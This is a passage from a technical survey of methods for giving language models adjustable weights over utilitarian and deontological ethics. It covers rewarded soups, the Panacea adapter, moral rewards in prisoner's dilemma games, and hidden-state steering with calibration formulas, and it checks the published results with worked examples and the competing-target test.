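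Neither formula guarantees that a 70 percent weight on the utilitarian parameters produces 70 percent utilitarian answers, because a model's output does not change in proportion to its parameters. Training has covered only the two extremes, where one theory has all the weight. Conditional language policy addresses this by sampling weights over the theories during training and optimising the merged model for each sample. It can also put the weights in the prompt, and the separate models can share some of their parameters.

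### Building the weights into an adapter

*Panacea* needs only one trained model, and the weights enter its parameters directly. Each layer of a language model contains large tables of numbers called matrices. A low-rank adapter leaves an original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction made from a few columns and rows, which takes far fewer parameters than changing the whole matrix. With two theories, the corrected matrix is

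W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ + s·αU·uUvUᵀ + s·αD·uDvDᵀ.

Each product uvᵀ is a table built from one column and one row. The first eight corrections apply at every setting. The last two belong to the theories, and the user's weights control their size. The scale s is learned separately for each matrix because every fixed value the researchers tried gave much worse results. During training, the program draws random weights, inserts them, and improves the model on the corresponding weighted sum.

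Because the weights enter linearly, the parameters move along a straight line as αU rises from 0 to 1, as they do in a soup. Unlike souping, this method trains the model at points all along the line.

Zhong and colleagues compared the methods by hypervolume, the size of the region that a method's trade-offs cover. On helpfulness and harmlessness, with Llama 1 and reinforcement learning, *Panacea* scored 915 and rewarded soups 517. With DPO the scores were nearly equal, at 0.322 and 0.319 on that experiment's scale. *Panacea* also did better than eleven models trained separately for eleven settings, which should have been the upper limit. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped with the other, but the separate models may have needed more training. They also describe *Panacea*'s trade-offs as more evenly spread than those of the soups, but by their own measures the soups'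 trade-offs were more even for Llama 2 with reinforcement learning.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the prompt-based method gave better trade-offs than ordinary rewarded soups. Soups made from models trained with online DPO reached the highest reward on each single objective, but did worse when the weight was split between objectives.

### What each design costs

For two theories and steps of 0.1, the designs compare as follows.

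| Design | Models trained | What the developer stores | To change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per setting | 11 | 11 models | Load another model |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 1 model | Edit the prompt |
| Rewarded soups, alignment vectors | 2 | 2 models | Merge the parameters again |
| Conditional language policy | 2, with optional sharing | Up to 2 models | Merge again |
| *Panacea* | 1 | The original model and 1 adapter | Replace two numbers per matrix |

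Adding a third theory raises the number of models in the first row to 66. A soup needs one more model, and the developer can keep the first two. The single-model designs need further training because the existing model was never trained with a weight for the new theory.

Cheng and colleagues measured the computing time for ten settings of two rewards with a 7-billion-parameter model. On their assistant task, separate models took 726.5 GPU hours, rewarded soups 69.5, a model given target rewards in the prompt 20.3, and their own method 11.3. Training ten separate models should take about five times as long as training the two that rewarded soups needs, but it took more than ten times as long, so the implementations probably differed in other respects. The two fastest methods also use supervised fine-tuning, which needs less computing than reinforcement learning.

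Merging is slower in use, since a service with many users has to build a different model for each combination of weights. For a first experiment with two theories, though, soups have a practical advantage because the developer can check that each pure model follows its theory before merging them, and can then try any weight without further training.

### A reward for each theory

These methods were built for helpfulness, harmlessness, conciseness, humour and similar qualities. To use them for weights over ethical theories, a developer needs one reward that scores answers by utilitarian standards and another that scores them by deontological standards.

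Rewards for training usually come from asking people to compare answers, but people may not reward the intended objective. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) reports an experiment on autonomous vehicles in which human raters were supposed to teach a utilitarian objective. They rewarded apparent heroism instead of the best outcome, and the vehicle learned to sacrifice itself. Its accuracy levelled off near 50 percent, whereas accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent with a reward computed directly from the simulated outcomes.

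Even accurate raters can distort the weights. Reward models usually assume that when two answers' rewards differ by d, a rater prefers the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The size of the difference therefore depends on how consistently the raters agree. Suppose 60 percent of raters judging welfare prefer the first of two answers, and 90 percent of those judging duty prefer the second. The reward differences are 0.41 and 2.20. With weights of αU = 0.7 on welfare and 0.3 on duty, the first answer's weighted advantage is 0.28 and the second's is 0.66, so the second wins. The first wins only when αU exceeds 0.84. Agreement among raters thus determines how much a gain under one theory counts against a loss under the other, and neither theory supports that. Gupta and colleagues rescale each reward to run from about 0 to 1, which sets this trade-off in another arbitrary way.

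A developer could have a language model judge the answers against a full definition of each theory. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *VALUEFLOW*, using personal values like benevolence. Several models rated the same texts from −10 to 10, and in 48 percent of cases they disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value. When the models ranked texts against each other instead, disagreement fell to 29 percent. Agreement with human labels on which of two texts expressed a value more strongly rose from 77.4 to 84.2 percent. Rankings look like the better basis for a moral reward, but a 29 percent disagreement rate is still high for a training signal.

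The training dilemmas also need answers that the theories rank differently. Gupta and colleagues chose pairs of rewards that conflict. If both theories rank a pair of answers the same way, that pair gets the same label at every weight. If 80 of 100 pairs are like this, only the other 20 can teach the model about the weights.

Finally, the studies above mostly measure how good the trade-offs are and how widely they spread. A model can do well on both and still produce the trade-off for a weight of 0.9 when the user asks for 0.7, so a developer would have to test calibration separately.

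### Moral rewards in repeated games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) wrote the moral rewards as formulas instead of using raters. They trained a small language model to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0.

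The utilitarian reward is the sum of the two players' payoffs. The deontological reward is a fixed penalty for defecting against someone who cooperated in the previous round, and zero otherwise. Training on these rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other games of the same general kind.

Tennant and colleagues trained one model per theory and left mixtures of moral rewards to future work. Their results suggest that this game would be a poor test of mixtures, because the model trained on the utilitarian reward also did well by the deontological standard. This is because cooperating adds 2 to the total payoff whatever the other player does and never incurs the deontological penalty. In a weighted sum of the two rewards, cooperation would be the best choice at every αU above zero, so changing the weight would have no visible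 effect.

A small change to the game would make the theories favor different actions. Suppose a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 1, for a total of 7, while mutual cooperation still totals 6 and the penalty is 3. In a single round, defecting against a cooperator now gains 1 on the utilitarian reward and loses 3 on the deontological one, so a model trained on the weighted sum should defect when αU is above 0.75. Testers could check whether the model switches from cooperating to defecting at that weight.

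*MoralReason* (2025) raises two objections to this work. The test games closely resemble the training game, so success on them is weak evidence of general moral reasoning. The training also rewards only the chosen action, without evaluating the model's reasons. *MoralReason* applies reinforcement learning to the reasoning as well, which is closer to what someone asking for moral advice needs. A formula can identify a broken duty exactly in a game with two moves, but no comparably simple formula exists for a paragraph about whether to keep a promise to a friend.

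### Setting the intensity of values

Kim and colleagues study ways to control how strongly ordinary text expresses a value. The only model they train is an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that a program can compare the values expressed in them. They steer language models without training them, mostly with prompts that set one of four intensities, from "strongly rejects" (−2) to "strongly values" (+2). They tested ten models on 500 questions and 32 values. Some of the values are duties from W. D. Ross's list, including fidelity, which covers keeping promises. To measure the result, they have a judge model rank each response among reference texts of known intensity.

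The models differed a good deal in how far they moved. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 moved furthest in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value such as benevolence. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the size of the differences matters more than the ranking.

The results for combinations are more relevant to framework weights. Two similar values combined roughly in the requested proportions, but when two values were opposed, the models tended to favour one at the expense of the other. When Kim and colleagues set five values at once to +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value at +2 dominated the response, and the negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. The weights matter when welfare and duty conflict, so a model might well treat a 70/30 prompt as if it were 95/5.

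Like the attributes in Adams and colleagues' system, the intensities are not shares of a whole, and the researchers calibrated each value's scale separately. A response that scores 8 on benevolence and 4 on fidelity therefore does not give benevolence twice the weight, and converting the scores to framework weights would again require an exchange rate.

A brief search of 2026 preprints found no language model trained on weighted moral theories. Yuan and colleagues' method accepts weights over utilitarianism and deontology, but it edits hidden states rather than parameters. The computation required hardly explains the gap, since Cheng and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models for a soup in under 70 GPU hours. Someone would first have to build two credible moral rewards and collect enough dilemmas on which the two rewards favor different answers.

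## Editing hidden states to match the weights

Developers who can run an open model but don't want to train it can edit its hidden states while it generates text. Until recently, they could push a model toward an ethical theory this way but couldn't tell how large a push would give that theory a weight of, say, 70 percent.

### A vector and a free coefficient

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied a steering vector's coefficient c in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. For each question, they took one answer expressing a concept and another expressing its opposite, and computed the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. The log-odds rose roughly linearly with c at small values, then flattened. The models wrote the most coherent and relevant text near c = 0, and quality declined as c moved away from 0 in either direction.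 Xu and colleagues suggest that a large positive or negative c moves the hidden state out of the region where the later layers work reliably.

Even on the straight part of the curve, c does not equal the share of utilitarian reasoning it produces. Suppose a model reasons as a utilitarian half the time without steering, and each unit of c adds 1 to the log-odds. Then c = 1 gives 73 percent, c = 2 gives 88 percent, and a user who wants 70 percent needs c = 0.85. In another model that also starts at half, but where each unit adds only 0.2, she needs c = 4.2. If the curve flattens at 60 percent, no value of c will reach 70 percent.

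Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, moved a small model between ethical schools by rescaling its activations, without adding a vector or setting a coefficient. The method compares the model's activations on a dilemma with its activations on two instructions. One is "Only moral duties matter to make a moral decision, regardless of the consequences", and the other swaps duties and consequences. To steer toward duty, the method subtracts the similarity to the second instruction from the similarity to the first, then multiplies the dilemma's activations by one plus the difference. If a token has a similarity of 0.6 to the duty instruction and 0.4 to the other, the method multiplies its activations by 1.2.

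Tlaie tried this on Gemma-2B with a dilemma about someone who discovers that a parent has committed a crime. Tlaie edited each of the model's 18 layers in turn, sampled five answers each time, and had two larger language models sort the answers into eight ethical schools. The answers moved toward the intended school, most clearly after edits to early or late layers. They also moved further than with plain vector addition, and drifted less toward unintended schools. In Tlaie's printed example, both steered answers still recommend reporting the parent, and only the reasons change.

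This edit can only be turned on or off, because the similarities fix its strength. A developer could multiply the difference by an adjustable number, but would then have to find the number that gives a weight of 70 percent, as with the steering vector.

### Finding where the theories part

At the July 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Yuan and colleagues presented a method that calculates the size of the edit from the requested weights. Its first stage, Convergent-Divergent Routing, selects where to edit. They suppose that some attention heads carry information relevant to both theories, and that the feed-forward units receiving it specialise in one theory or the other. Editing at these branch points should change the model's ethical framework while leaving most other computations unchanged.

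To find the heads, they use ETHICS, a set of labelled moral questions that Hendrycks and others published in 2021. They take 18,200 questions that ask whether an action is acceptable "from a deontological perspective" and 13,700 that ask which of two situations is "more pleasant from a utilitarian perspective". For every head, they record its output at the last token of each question and fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts the label. A head counts as relevant to a theory if its probe's predictions on held-out questions correlate well enough with the labels. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the cut-off is a rank correlation of 0.40 for both theories. A head that meets the cut-off for both theories is a shared head.

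Choosing the feed-forward units needs no labels. Each unit has a reading vector, which it multiplies with the hidden state to help compute its number. The output layer has one vector per token, and a hidden state that points along a token's vector makes that token more likely. Yuan and colleagues multiply the output vector for the first token of "deontology" with every unit's reading vector. On Llama, the units that score at least half a standard deviation above their layer's average count as deontological. The same procedure with "utilitarianism" gives the utilitarian units.

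A layer is a branch point if it has at least one shared head and the overlap between its two sets of units is below a threshold. The overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The threshold was 1 for all three models, so a layer fails this condition only if the two sets are identical. In practice one shared head is enough, so the method is selective about units within a layer but not very selective about layers. The edits cover 25 of 32 layers in Llama, 24 of 32 in Vicuna-7B and 17 of 32 in Yi-1.5-6B-Chat.

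The divergence between the utilitarian and deontological units is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their overlap is close to chance. In Llama, about 31 percent of the units in a layer count as utilitarian, 30 percent as deontological and 10 percent as both, while two unrelated selections of those sizes would share about 9 percent of the layer. The overlaps in Vicuna and Yi are just as close to chance, so the first tokens of any two unrelated words might divide a layer in much the same way.

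### Gating the unwanted branch

Suppose the user asks for pure utilitarianism. At each branch point, the program computes the input the feed-forward units would receive if the shared heads contributed nothing. It uses this reduced input to recompute the units that are deontological but not utilitarian, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the shared heads supply 3 of the 4 points of input to one of these units, its input falls to 1. The unit can still receive signals from the other heads and from earlier layers. The gate affects 15 to 26 percent of the units in a layer, depending on the model and the theory.

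Yuan and colleagues tested the gate on the same 495 Reddit dilemmas, shortened by GPT-4o-mini, that they used for their prompt baseline. They also used the same score, the probability of "utilitarianism" relative to "deontology" just after the words "From a".

| Model | Utilitarian share without edits, percent | Gated toward utilitarianism | Gated toward deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62 | 84 | 20 |
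| Vicuna-7B | 81 | 61 | 15 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58 | 89 | 16 |

The gate moved Llama and Yi toward the requested theory. It moved Vicuna the wrong way, since gating the deontological branch lowered the utilitarian share from 81 to 61 percent. Yuan and colleagues call this a "milder response" and conclude that the gate reliably moves all three models toward the requested theory, but the Vicuna result contradicts that conclusion. The gate also has a weaker effect than a prompt requesting 100 or 0 percent. Its main use is to produce data for the next stage.

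### Extracting a pair of directions

For graded control, Yuan and colleagues run each model twice on 14,167 other Reddit dilemmas, once with the deontological branch gated and once with the utilitarian branch gated. At every branch-point layer, they average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. This gives each layer two sets of points, one utilitarian and one deontological.

An ordinary steering vector would run from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. They instead use Common Spatial Patterns (CSP), a technique from the analysis of electrical brain signals, which compares how widely the clouds spread. Let S_U and S_D be the two clouds' covariance matrices, which record their spread in every direction. For a direction w, CSP maximises the ratio

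wᵀS_U w / wᵀS_D w,

which is the utilitarian cloud's variance along w divided by the deontological cloud's. The solutions satisfy

S_U w = λ S_D w,

where λ is the ratio itself. The solution with the largest λ, scaled to length one, becomes the utilitarian direction u. The solution with the smallest λ becomes the deontological direction d.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers instead of several thousand. The utilitarian cloud has a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the deontological cloud has variances of 1 and 2, and the two numbers are uncorrelated within each cloud. The ratio of utilitarian to deontological variance is then 4 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so u = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1).

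Both clouds come from the same posts, so they share much variation in topic and wording. A direction along which both vary strongly has a ratio near 1, so CSP does not select it. At Llama's layer 17, the clouds overlap heavily on a standard plot of their largest variation but separate clearly along u and d.

However, CSP subtracts each cloud's average before comparing them. It therefore finds a direction in which the utilitarian points vary more, but not necessarily one along which they lie further on average. A direction and its opposite also have the same ratio, so CSP doesn't determine which of the two is more utilitarian. The next stage depends on the sign because it treats a larger projection on u as more utilitarian. The paper doesn't explain how the signs were chosen. Anyone applying the method to a new model should check them in every layer.

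### Solving for the size of the edit

The last stage, Dual Logit Calibration, calculates the edit from the requested weights. It starts by measuring how far the hidden state h points along each direction, scaled by a positive constant k:

s_U = k u·h
s_D = k d·h.

The softmax function turns these two scores into shares that sum to one. The utilitarian share is

e^(s_U) / (e^(s_U) + e^(s_D)).

The program needs a change Δ that makes this share equal αU. Dividing the deontological share by the utilitarian one leaves e^(s_D − s_U), so after the edit this must equal αD/αU. Taking logarithms, and writing a for d − u, gives

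k a·(h + Δ) = ln(αD/αU),

which rearranges to

a·Δ = b, where b = (1/k) ln(αD/αU) − a·h.

Many changes satisfy this equation, and Yuan and colleagues choose the shortest in order to disturb the model as little as possible. Any part of Δ at right angles to a would lengthen the edit and add nothing to a·Δ, so the shortest edit lies entirely along a. If Δ = t a, then t‖a‖² = b, and therefore

Δ = (b / ‖a‖²) a.

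Suppose u = (1, 0), d = (0, 1), k = 1 and h = (2, 1), and the user asks for αU = 0.3.

1. The scores are 2 and 1, so the utilitarian share starts at e²/(e² + e), or 0.731.
2. The required difference between the scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847.
3. Since a = (−1, 1), the current difference a·h is −1, and b = 0.847 + 1 = 1.847.
4. The squared length of a is 2, so Δ = 0.924 × (−1, 1) = (−0.924, 0.924).
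5. The new hidden state is about (1.076, 1.924). Its scores differ by 0.847 (to rounding), and its utilitarian share is 0.3.

The state h = (0, 3) already leans heavily toward deontology, with a utilitarian share of 0.047. The same calculation moves it in the opposite direction, to the same endpoint of (1.076, 1.924). Adding the vector (−0.924, 0.924), as ordinary steering would, would instead lower the utilitarian share from about 5 percent to under 1 percent.

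Dual Logit Calibration therefore replaces the model's balance between the two directions with the requested one. If the model leans toward duty in the Saturday dilemma and toward welfare in another case, the edit gives both cases the same balance of projections. This suits a user who wants a fixed mixture of answers better than one who wants the strength of each theory's reasons to matter, because the edit removes some of the information about how strongly each theory applies to the case. The answers can still differ between cases because other parts of the hidden state remain.

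The program repeats the edit at every branch-point layer for every new token. The projections match the weights by construction, but the derivation does not guarantee that the text will. This is because the model computes token probabilities from its whole final hidden state, not just the two projections, and because u and d are directions in which the clouds spread, not directions for the words in the score.

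The difference between the projections on d and u depends on the constant k. For a request of 30 percent, the projection on d exceeds the projection on u by 0.85 when k = 1, by 8.5 when k = 0.1, and by 0.085 when k = 10. The utilitarian share of the projections is exactly 0.3 in all three cases, but the hidden states differ considerably, and the text presumably would too. The method therefore still has a free coefficient, though the developer sets it once and the user never sees it. Yuan and colleagues used k = 1 for all three models, and experiments are needed to determine whether that value calibrates the text.

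Weights of exactly 0 and 1 would require an infinite difference between the scores, so the program adds a small constant to each weight. The size of the edit at 0 and 1 depends on that constant.

### How closely the text follows

The table gives the utilitarian share of the text at each setting, calculated from the published deviations in the same way as for the prompt baseline.

| Requested αU, percent | Llama | Vicuna | Yi |
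|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 86.1 |
| 90 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 83.5 |
| 80 | 82.7 | 93.7 | 78.0 |
| 70 | 72.3 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
| 60 | 62.1 | 57.4 | 72.3 |
| 50 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 70.0 |
| 40 | 40.7 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| 30 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 17.0 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 15.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 0.3 | 10.8 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| Average error, points | 2.2 | 4.7 | 8.6 |

Llama stays within five points of the request throughout, a large improvement on the switch-like behaviour of the prompt (average error 15.1 points). Vicuna is accurate between 30 and 60 percent but levels off near the ends. Yi's share falls by only 16 points as the request drops from 100 to 50 percent, so a user who lowered the request from 90 to 60 percent would hardly notice a change. It then falls by 53 points between 50 and 30 percent.

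Vicuna's figures also include an extra correction, because without it the method couldn't reliably separate requested weights above one half from those below. Yuan and colleagues first gate Vicuna toward the theory with the larger weight, then apply the calibrated edit. Oddly, this works above one half, even though the same gate alone had made Vicuna less utilitarian. They leave the cause to future work. Until someone finds it, a developer can't predict whether a new model will need the correction.

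They compared the method with two other ways of editing hidden states. One edits only the attention heads that best predict the ETHICS labels, as other researchers had done for political views. Its average errors were 10.7 points on Llama and 16.0 on Vicuna. The other edits the residual stream at a single layer, using directions from prompts that name each theory, and its errors were 9.7 and 16.3 points. Both baselines also used Dual Logit Calibration, so the comparison tests where to edit and how to find the directions, but not whether the formula beats an ordinary steering vector combined with the kind of lookup table that could correct a prompt.

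The ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, give a better idea of what produces the accuracy on Llama.

| Version | Average error, points |
|---|---|
| Full method | 2.2 |
| Edit layer 17 only | 10.3 |
| Edit the feed-forward output, not the residual stream | 15.9 |
| Take the directions from prompts that name each theory, not from gated runs | 38.7 |

When the directions came from explicit prompts, a request for a 50 percent utilitarian share produced 97 percent. The gated runs therefore seem to matter a good deal, even though the gate is a poor switch by itself. The figure for layer 17 may not cover all 495 dilemmas, because it equals the error that Yuan and colleagues report for the 100 dilemmas they used to choose the layer. The same is true of the figure for the single-layer baseline.

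Replacing CSP also made the results much worse. Contrastive principal component analysis, which identifies variation present in one dataset and absent from another, left Llama's share at about 85 percent or higher at all six settings tested. With a supervised method that identifies directions related to the labels, the share changed abruptly and at the wrong point, from 96 percent at a request of 40 to 42 percent at a request of 20. Some of this may be due to scale. If these tests also used k = 1, another value might have spread the responses more evenly.

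Yuan and colleagues ran three further tests on Llama. Extracting the directions from a different set of 14,167 Reddit posts gave an average error of 3.3 points, so the method doesn't depend heavily on the particular posts. The error rose to 6.1 points when they used DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday dilemmas, with 1,160 for extraction and 200 for evaluation. The share was 53.5 percent at a request of 50 and 22.7 percent at a request of 40, so lowering the setting by 10 points reduced the share by about 31 points. When they replaced deontology with justice as the rival theory, the error was 7.9 points, and the share fell from 61.8 to 23.2 percent between the same two settings. They describe these results as strong and consistent with the main experiment. That seems generous, since the last two tests produced no shares in part of the middle range, though they tested only steps of 10 and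 settings such as 45 might fill the gap.

The edits do limited damage to other abilities. The models answered trivia questions, solved arithmetic word problems and translated between English and French about as well as before at most settings. Performance dropped noticeably only on Vicuna and Yi as αU approached zero, where the formula requires a large difference between the projections. GPT-4o rated 500 steered answers from each model for coherence and fluency, and the averages ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 out of 5. Steering increased the time per token by 52 percent on Llama, 15 percent on Vicuna and 39 percent on Yi, which Yuan and colleagues call a slight overhead. All three models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Many newer models arrange their attention heads in groups that share some computations, and the search for branch points has yet to be adapted to them.

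### The questions behind the chosen heads

The choice of heads depends on the ETHICS dataset. According to Yuan and colleagues, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin raised concerns in 2024 about the quality of its labels and about prompts that may give too little context for a reliable judgment. For example, whether "I didn't help my friend move" describes a wrong act depends on whether the speaker had promised to help.

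Yuan and colleagues answer that the heads work well despite these faults. They use ETHICS only to help locate the branch points, and take the directions and the tests from Reddit dilemmas. They also point out that the ETHICS tasks take different forms, such as judging one act or comparing two situations, and that the steering is stable across them.

This defends the steering results well, since they don't depend on what the heads represent, but it defends the explanation less well. The utilitarian questions are about which situation is more pleasant, and a head could help to answer them by tracking pleasant-sounding events, without representing the idea of adding up everyone's welfare. A head that also predicts whether an act is acceptable may represent a general distinction between good and bad. In that case, the shared heads would be the parts of the model that evaluate things, and the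 theories would not necessarily compete there.

To help settle this, a researcher could pick the same number of heads at random, choose the units with two unrelated words, and run the rest of the method unchanged. The published ablations include neither substitution. If this control version calibrated the text just as well, the method would still be useful, but the account of branching pathways would lose its main support.

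### What the measured share records

The score depends on which theory the model names, and the model has already judged the narrator by the time it writes "From a". The score also uses the first tokens of "utilitarianism" and "deontology", the same tokens used to select the feed-forward units. Suppressing units that respond to "deontology" could make the model less likely to write the word without making its reasoning any less deontological.

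Yuan and colleagues chose this score because even human readers find it hard to say how utilitarian a piece of free text is, whereas a token probability is continuous and easy to reproduce. They also counted the names the models wrote, and the two measures differed by only about one percentage point on average.

Under either measure, no answer can be mixed. The researchers discarded answers that analysed a dilemma from both perspectives or ignored the required opening. With the gate alone, they discarded about 1 percent of answers on Llama and 11 to 15 percent on Yi. Mixing seems to be normal in longer answers. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* reports that, across six models, more than half of consecutive reasoning steps switch from one framework to another. One-sentence reasons leave little room for such switching.

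In this experiment, a 70 percent weight on utilitarianism means that 70 percent of answers should name it. Llama names utilitarianism about 72 times in 100 and deontology the rest of the time, but no single answer is based on a 70 to 30 weighting of welfare against duty. Choosing at random between two prompts gives the same result with less work.

The edit could still have one advantage over a random draw. An average of 70 percent might mean that the model has a 70 percent chance of naming utilitarianism on every dilemma, or that it almost always names utilitarianism on 70 percent of the dilemmas and deontology on the others. The second pattern would be more useful than a random draw if the model used utilitarian reasons where welfare was the main issue and deontological ones where somebody had broken a promise. A researcher could check this by sorting the dilemmas by subject and comparing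 their scores at the same setting.

Yuan and colleagues asked native English speakers to read 100 answers each from Llama and Vicuna and judge whether the justification matched the named perspective. It did in 81 percent of Llama's answers and 85 percent of Vicuna's, which is evidence that the edit changes more than the label. The mismatches also imply that calibration is worse for reasons than for names. Suppose every mismatched Llama answer gives the other theory's reasons, and mismatches are equally common for both theories. If the names were perfectly calibrated, a request for 70 percent would produce that theory's reasons in about 62 percent of answers (0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.19), and a request for 100 percent would produce them in 81 percent.

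The readers also saw the theory's name before the justification, which may have made them more willing to accept a vague reason as a match. A stricter test would show them the same sentences with the names removed or swapped. This test is especially important because *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that directions for different moral systems can substitute for one another.

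Yuan and colleagues also tried a question that names neither utilitarianism nor deontology. They asked Llama which principle should take priority in general, A (never violating rights or duties) or B (maximising overall welfare). They ran the question 495 times at each setting, and the average error was 4.8 points. Llama chose B in 73 percent of runs at a request of 70 and in 23 percent at a request of 30, but in every run at 90 and in none at 10. This result is the best evidence that the edit affects more than the choice between the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", though it would be stronger if half of the runs had swapped the letters. The question also contains no dilemma, so it measures how often Llama endorses a general principle but doesn't show how Llama would apply it to a case like the promise and the shelter.

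## Testing whether an edit delivers the named framework

A steering vector built from a Kantian instruction can make answers more Kantian through effects that aren't specific to Kantianism. Unlike a neutral instruction, the Kantian one calls for a moral theory and specifies which one. The vector is the average difference in hidden states between the two instructions, so it contains both effects. In the Saturday case, adding it to the model might produce a longer discussion of promises, rights and everyone's welfare, which would raise the answer's utilitarian score as well as its Kantian score.

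Researchers usually compare a steered model with the unsteered model and with the same model steered by a random vector. Neither comparison shows whether the edit delivers the named framework, because a random vector isn't aimed at any moral theory. In October 2026, Xu and Sun proposed a stricter comparison, which they call the competing-target test.

### The rival vector as the control

To test a Kantian vector, you build a utilitarian vector by the same procedure from the same dilemmas, add each to the model in turn, and score every answer for both theories. Whatever the two requests have in common affects both vectors and cancels out when you compare them. You also try ordinary instructions to follow each theory, which should raise the requested theory's score and lower its rival's. If they don't, the scores don't distinguish the theories, and you can't conclude anything from finding no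 difference between the vectors.

Xu and Sun scored the answers with a larger language model, Qwen3.5-27B. For each theory, the model awarded up to two points for the standard the answer used, two for applying that standard to the situation, and two for how well the standard supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer earns nothing for naming a theory or for reaching the theory's usual verdict. The scores for the two theories don't have to sum to one, so an answer can score highly on both.

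The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Kantian instruction | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Utilitarian instruction | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20. If a random vector raises it by only 0.02, the Kantian vector passes the usual comparison. *Selectivity* is the change in the requested theory's score minus the change in its rival's. The Kantian vector's selectivity is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, and the Kantian instruction's is 0.50 − (−0.40) = 0.90.

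*Specificity* is the requested theory's score under its own vector minus that score under the rival theory's vector. Here it is 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02 for the Kantian vector and 0.68 − 0.66 = 0.02 for the utilitarian one. The two vectors' average specificity always equals their average selectivity, because the unsteered scores cancel.

Xu and Sun report the average specificity of the two vectors because one vector may contain a stronger general request for moral theory than the other. Suppose neither vector has an effect specific to its theory, but the Kantian one raises both scores by 0.15 and the utilitarian one raises both by 0.10. Specificity is then 0.05 for the Kantian vector and −0.05 for the utilitarian one, and the average is correctly zero. These errors don't fully cancel if the general request affects one score more than the other, but the remaining error is usually small.

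### How small a difference counts as none

A small or noisy sample can hide a real difference between two vectors, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that they are interchangeable. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter and must show that the true difference is smaller. Xu and Sun chose 1/12, or about 0.083, which is half a point on the six-point rubric. To count as useful, a vector also had to raise its own theory's score by at least that much.

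A pair of vectors counts as below the margin if the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its average specificity is under 1/12 (about 0.083) and a second statistical test gives the same result. It counts as framework-specific if the average is at least 1/12 and reliably above zero. Any other pair is undetermined. In the invented example, the pair with an average of 0.02 would be below the margin if its upper bound were 0.05 and the second test confirmed this, but undetermined if the bound were 0.12.

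### What happened in three models

Xu and Sun ran the test on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, all newer than the models that Yuan and colleagues edited. The dilemmas came from *MoReBench* and from MoralChoice, a set of scenarios with two available actions each. For 64 dilemmas, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of 32, once under a neutral instruction and once under an instruction that defined one of the theories. They built one vector for each combination of two theories, two sources, two samples of dilemmas, two positions of the instruction (before or after the dilemma) and three ways of extracting a direction, for a total of 48 vectors per model.

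They fixed the vectors, strengths and analysis rules before scoring any answer to the eight dilemmas reserved for the main evaluation. They then repeated the most important setting, the averaged difference at the larger of two strengths, on 24 more dilemmas. The last two rows below show the results for that setting across all 32 dilemmas.

| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of an instruction that names the theory | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
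| Selectivity of an instruction that defines it | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Highest upper bound on specificity, six vector settings | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Specificity over 32 dilemmas | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Pairs of vectors giving identical answers | 5 percent | 8 percent | 33 percent |

The instructions separated the theories very well, while all 18 vector settings (six per model) fell below the margin. The identical answers are useful evidence because no evaluator could score them differently. At the lower strength, they made up 59 percent of Qwen's pairs. Most of Qwen's identical answers also matched the unsteered answer, so in those cases the edit had not changed the answer.

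In one dilemma, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without steering, OLMo's answer is to follow the policy because falsifying evidence is dishonest and could harm an innocent student. Adding either vector barely changes the answer, and its Kantian and utilitarian scores both stay at 0.83. When the model is instructed to reason as a Kantian, its recommendation is the same, but the justification becomes that nobody could will falsifying evidence as a universal rule. The Kantian score rises to 1, and the utilitarian score falls to 0.

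The strengths in this experiment were modest. The larger strength was between a sixth and a half of what Xu and Sun call the natural norm, the size of the average shift that the instruction produces in the hidden state. No setting met their requirements for a useful vector on the eight reserved dilemmas. Three settings had passed on the four development dilemmas, with gains of about 0.1, but they slightly lowered the score they were supposed to raise on the reserved ones. Two vectors that do almost nothing are also interchangeable, so the main result could partly reflect weak edits.

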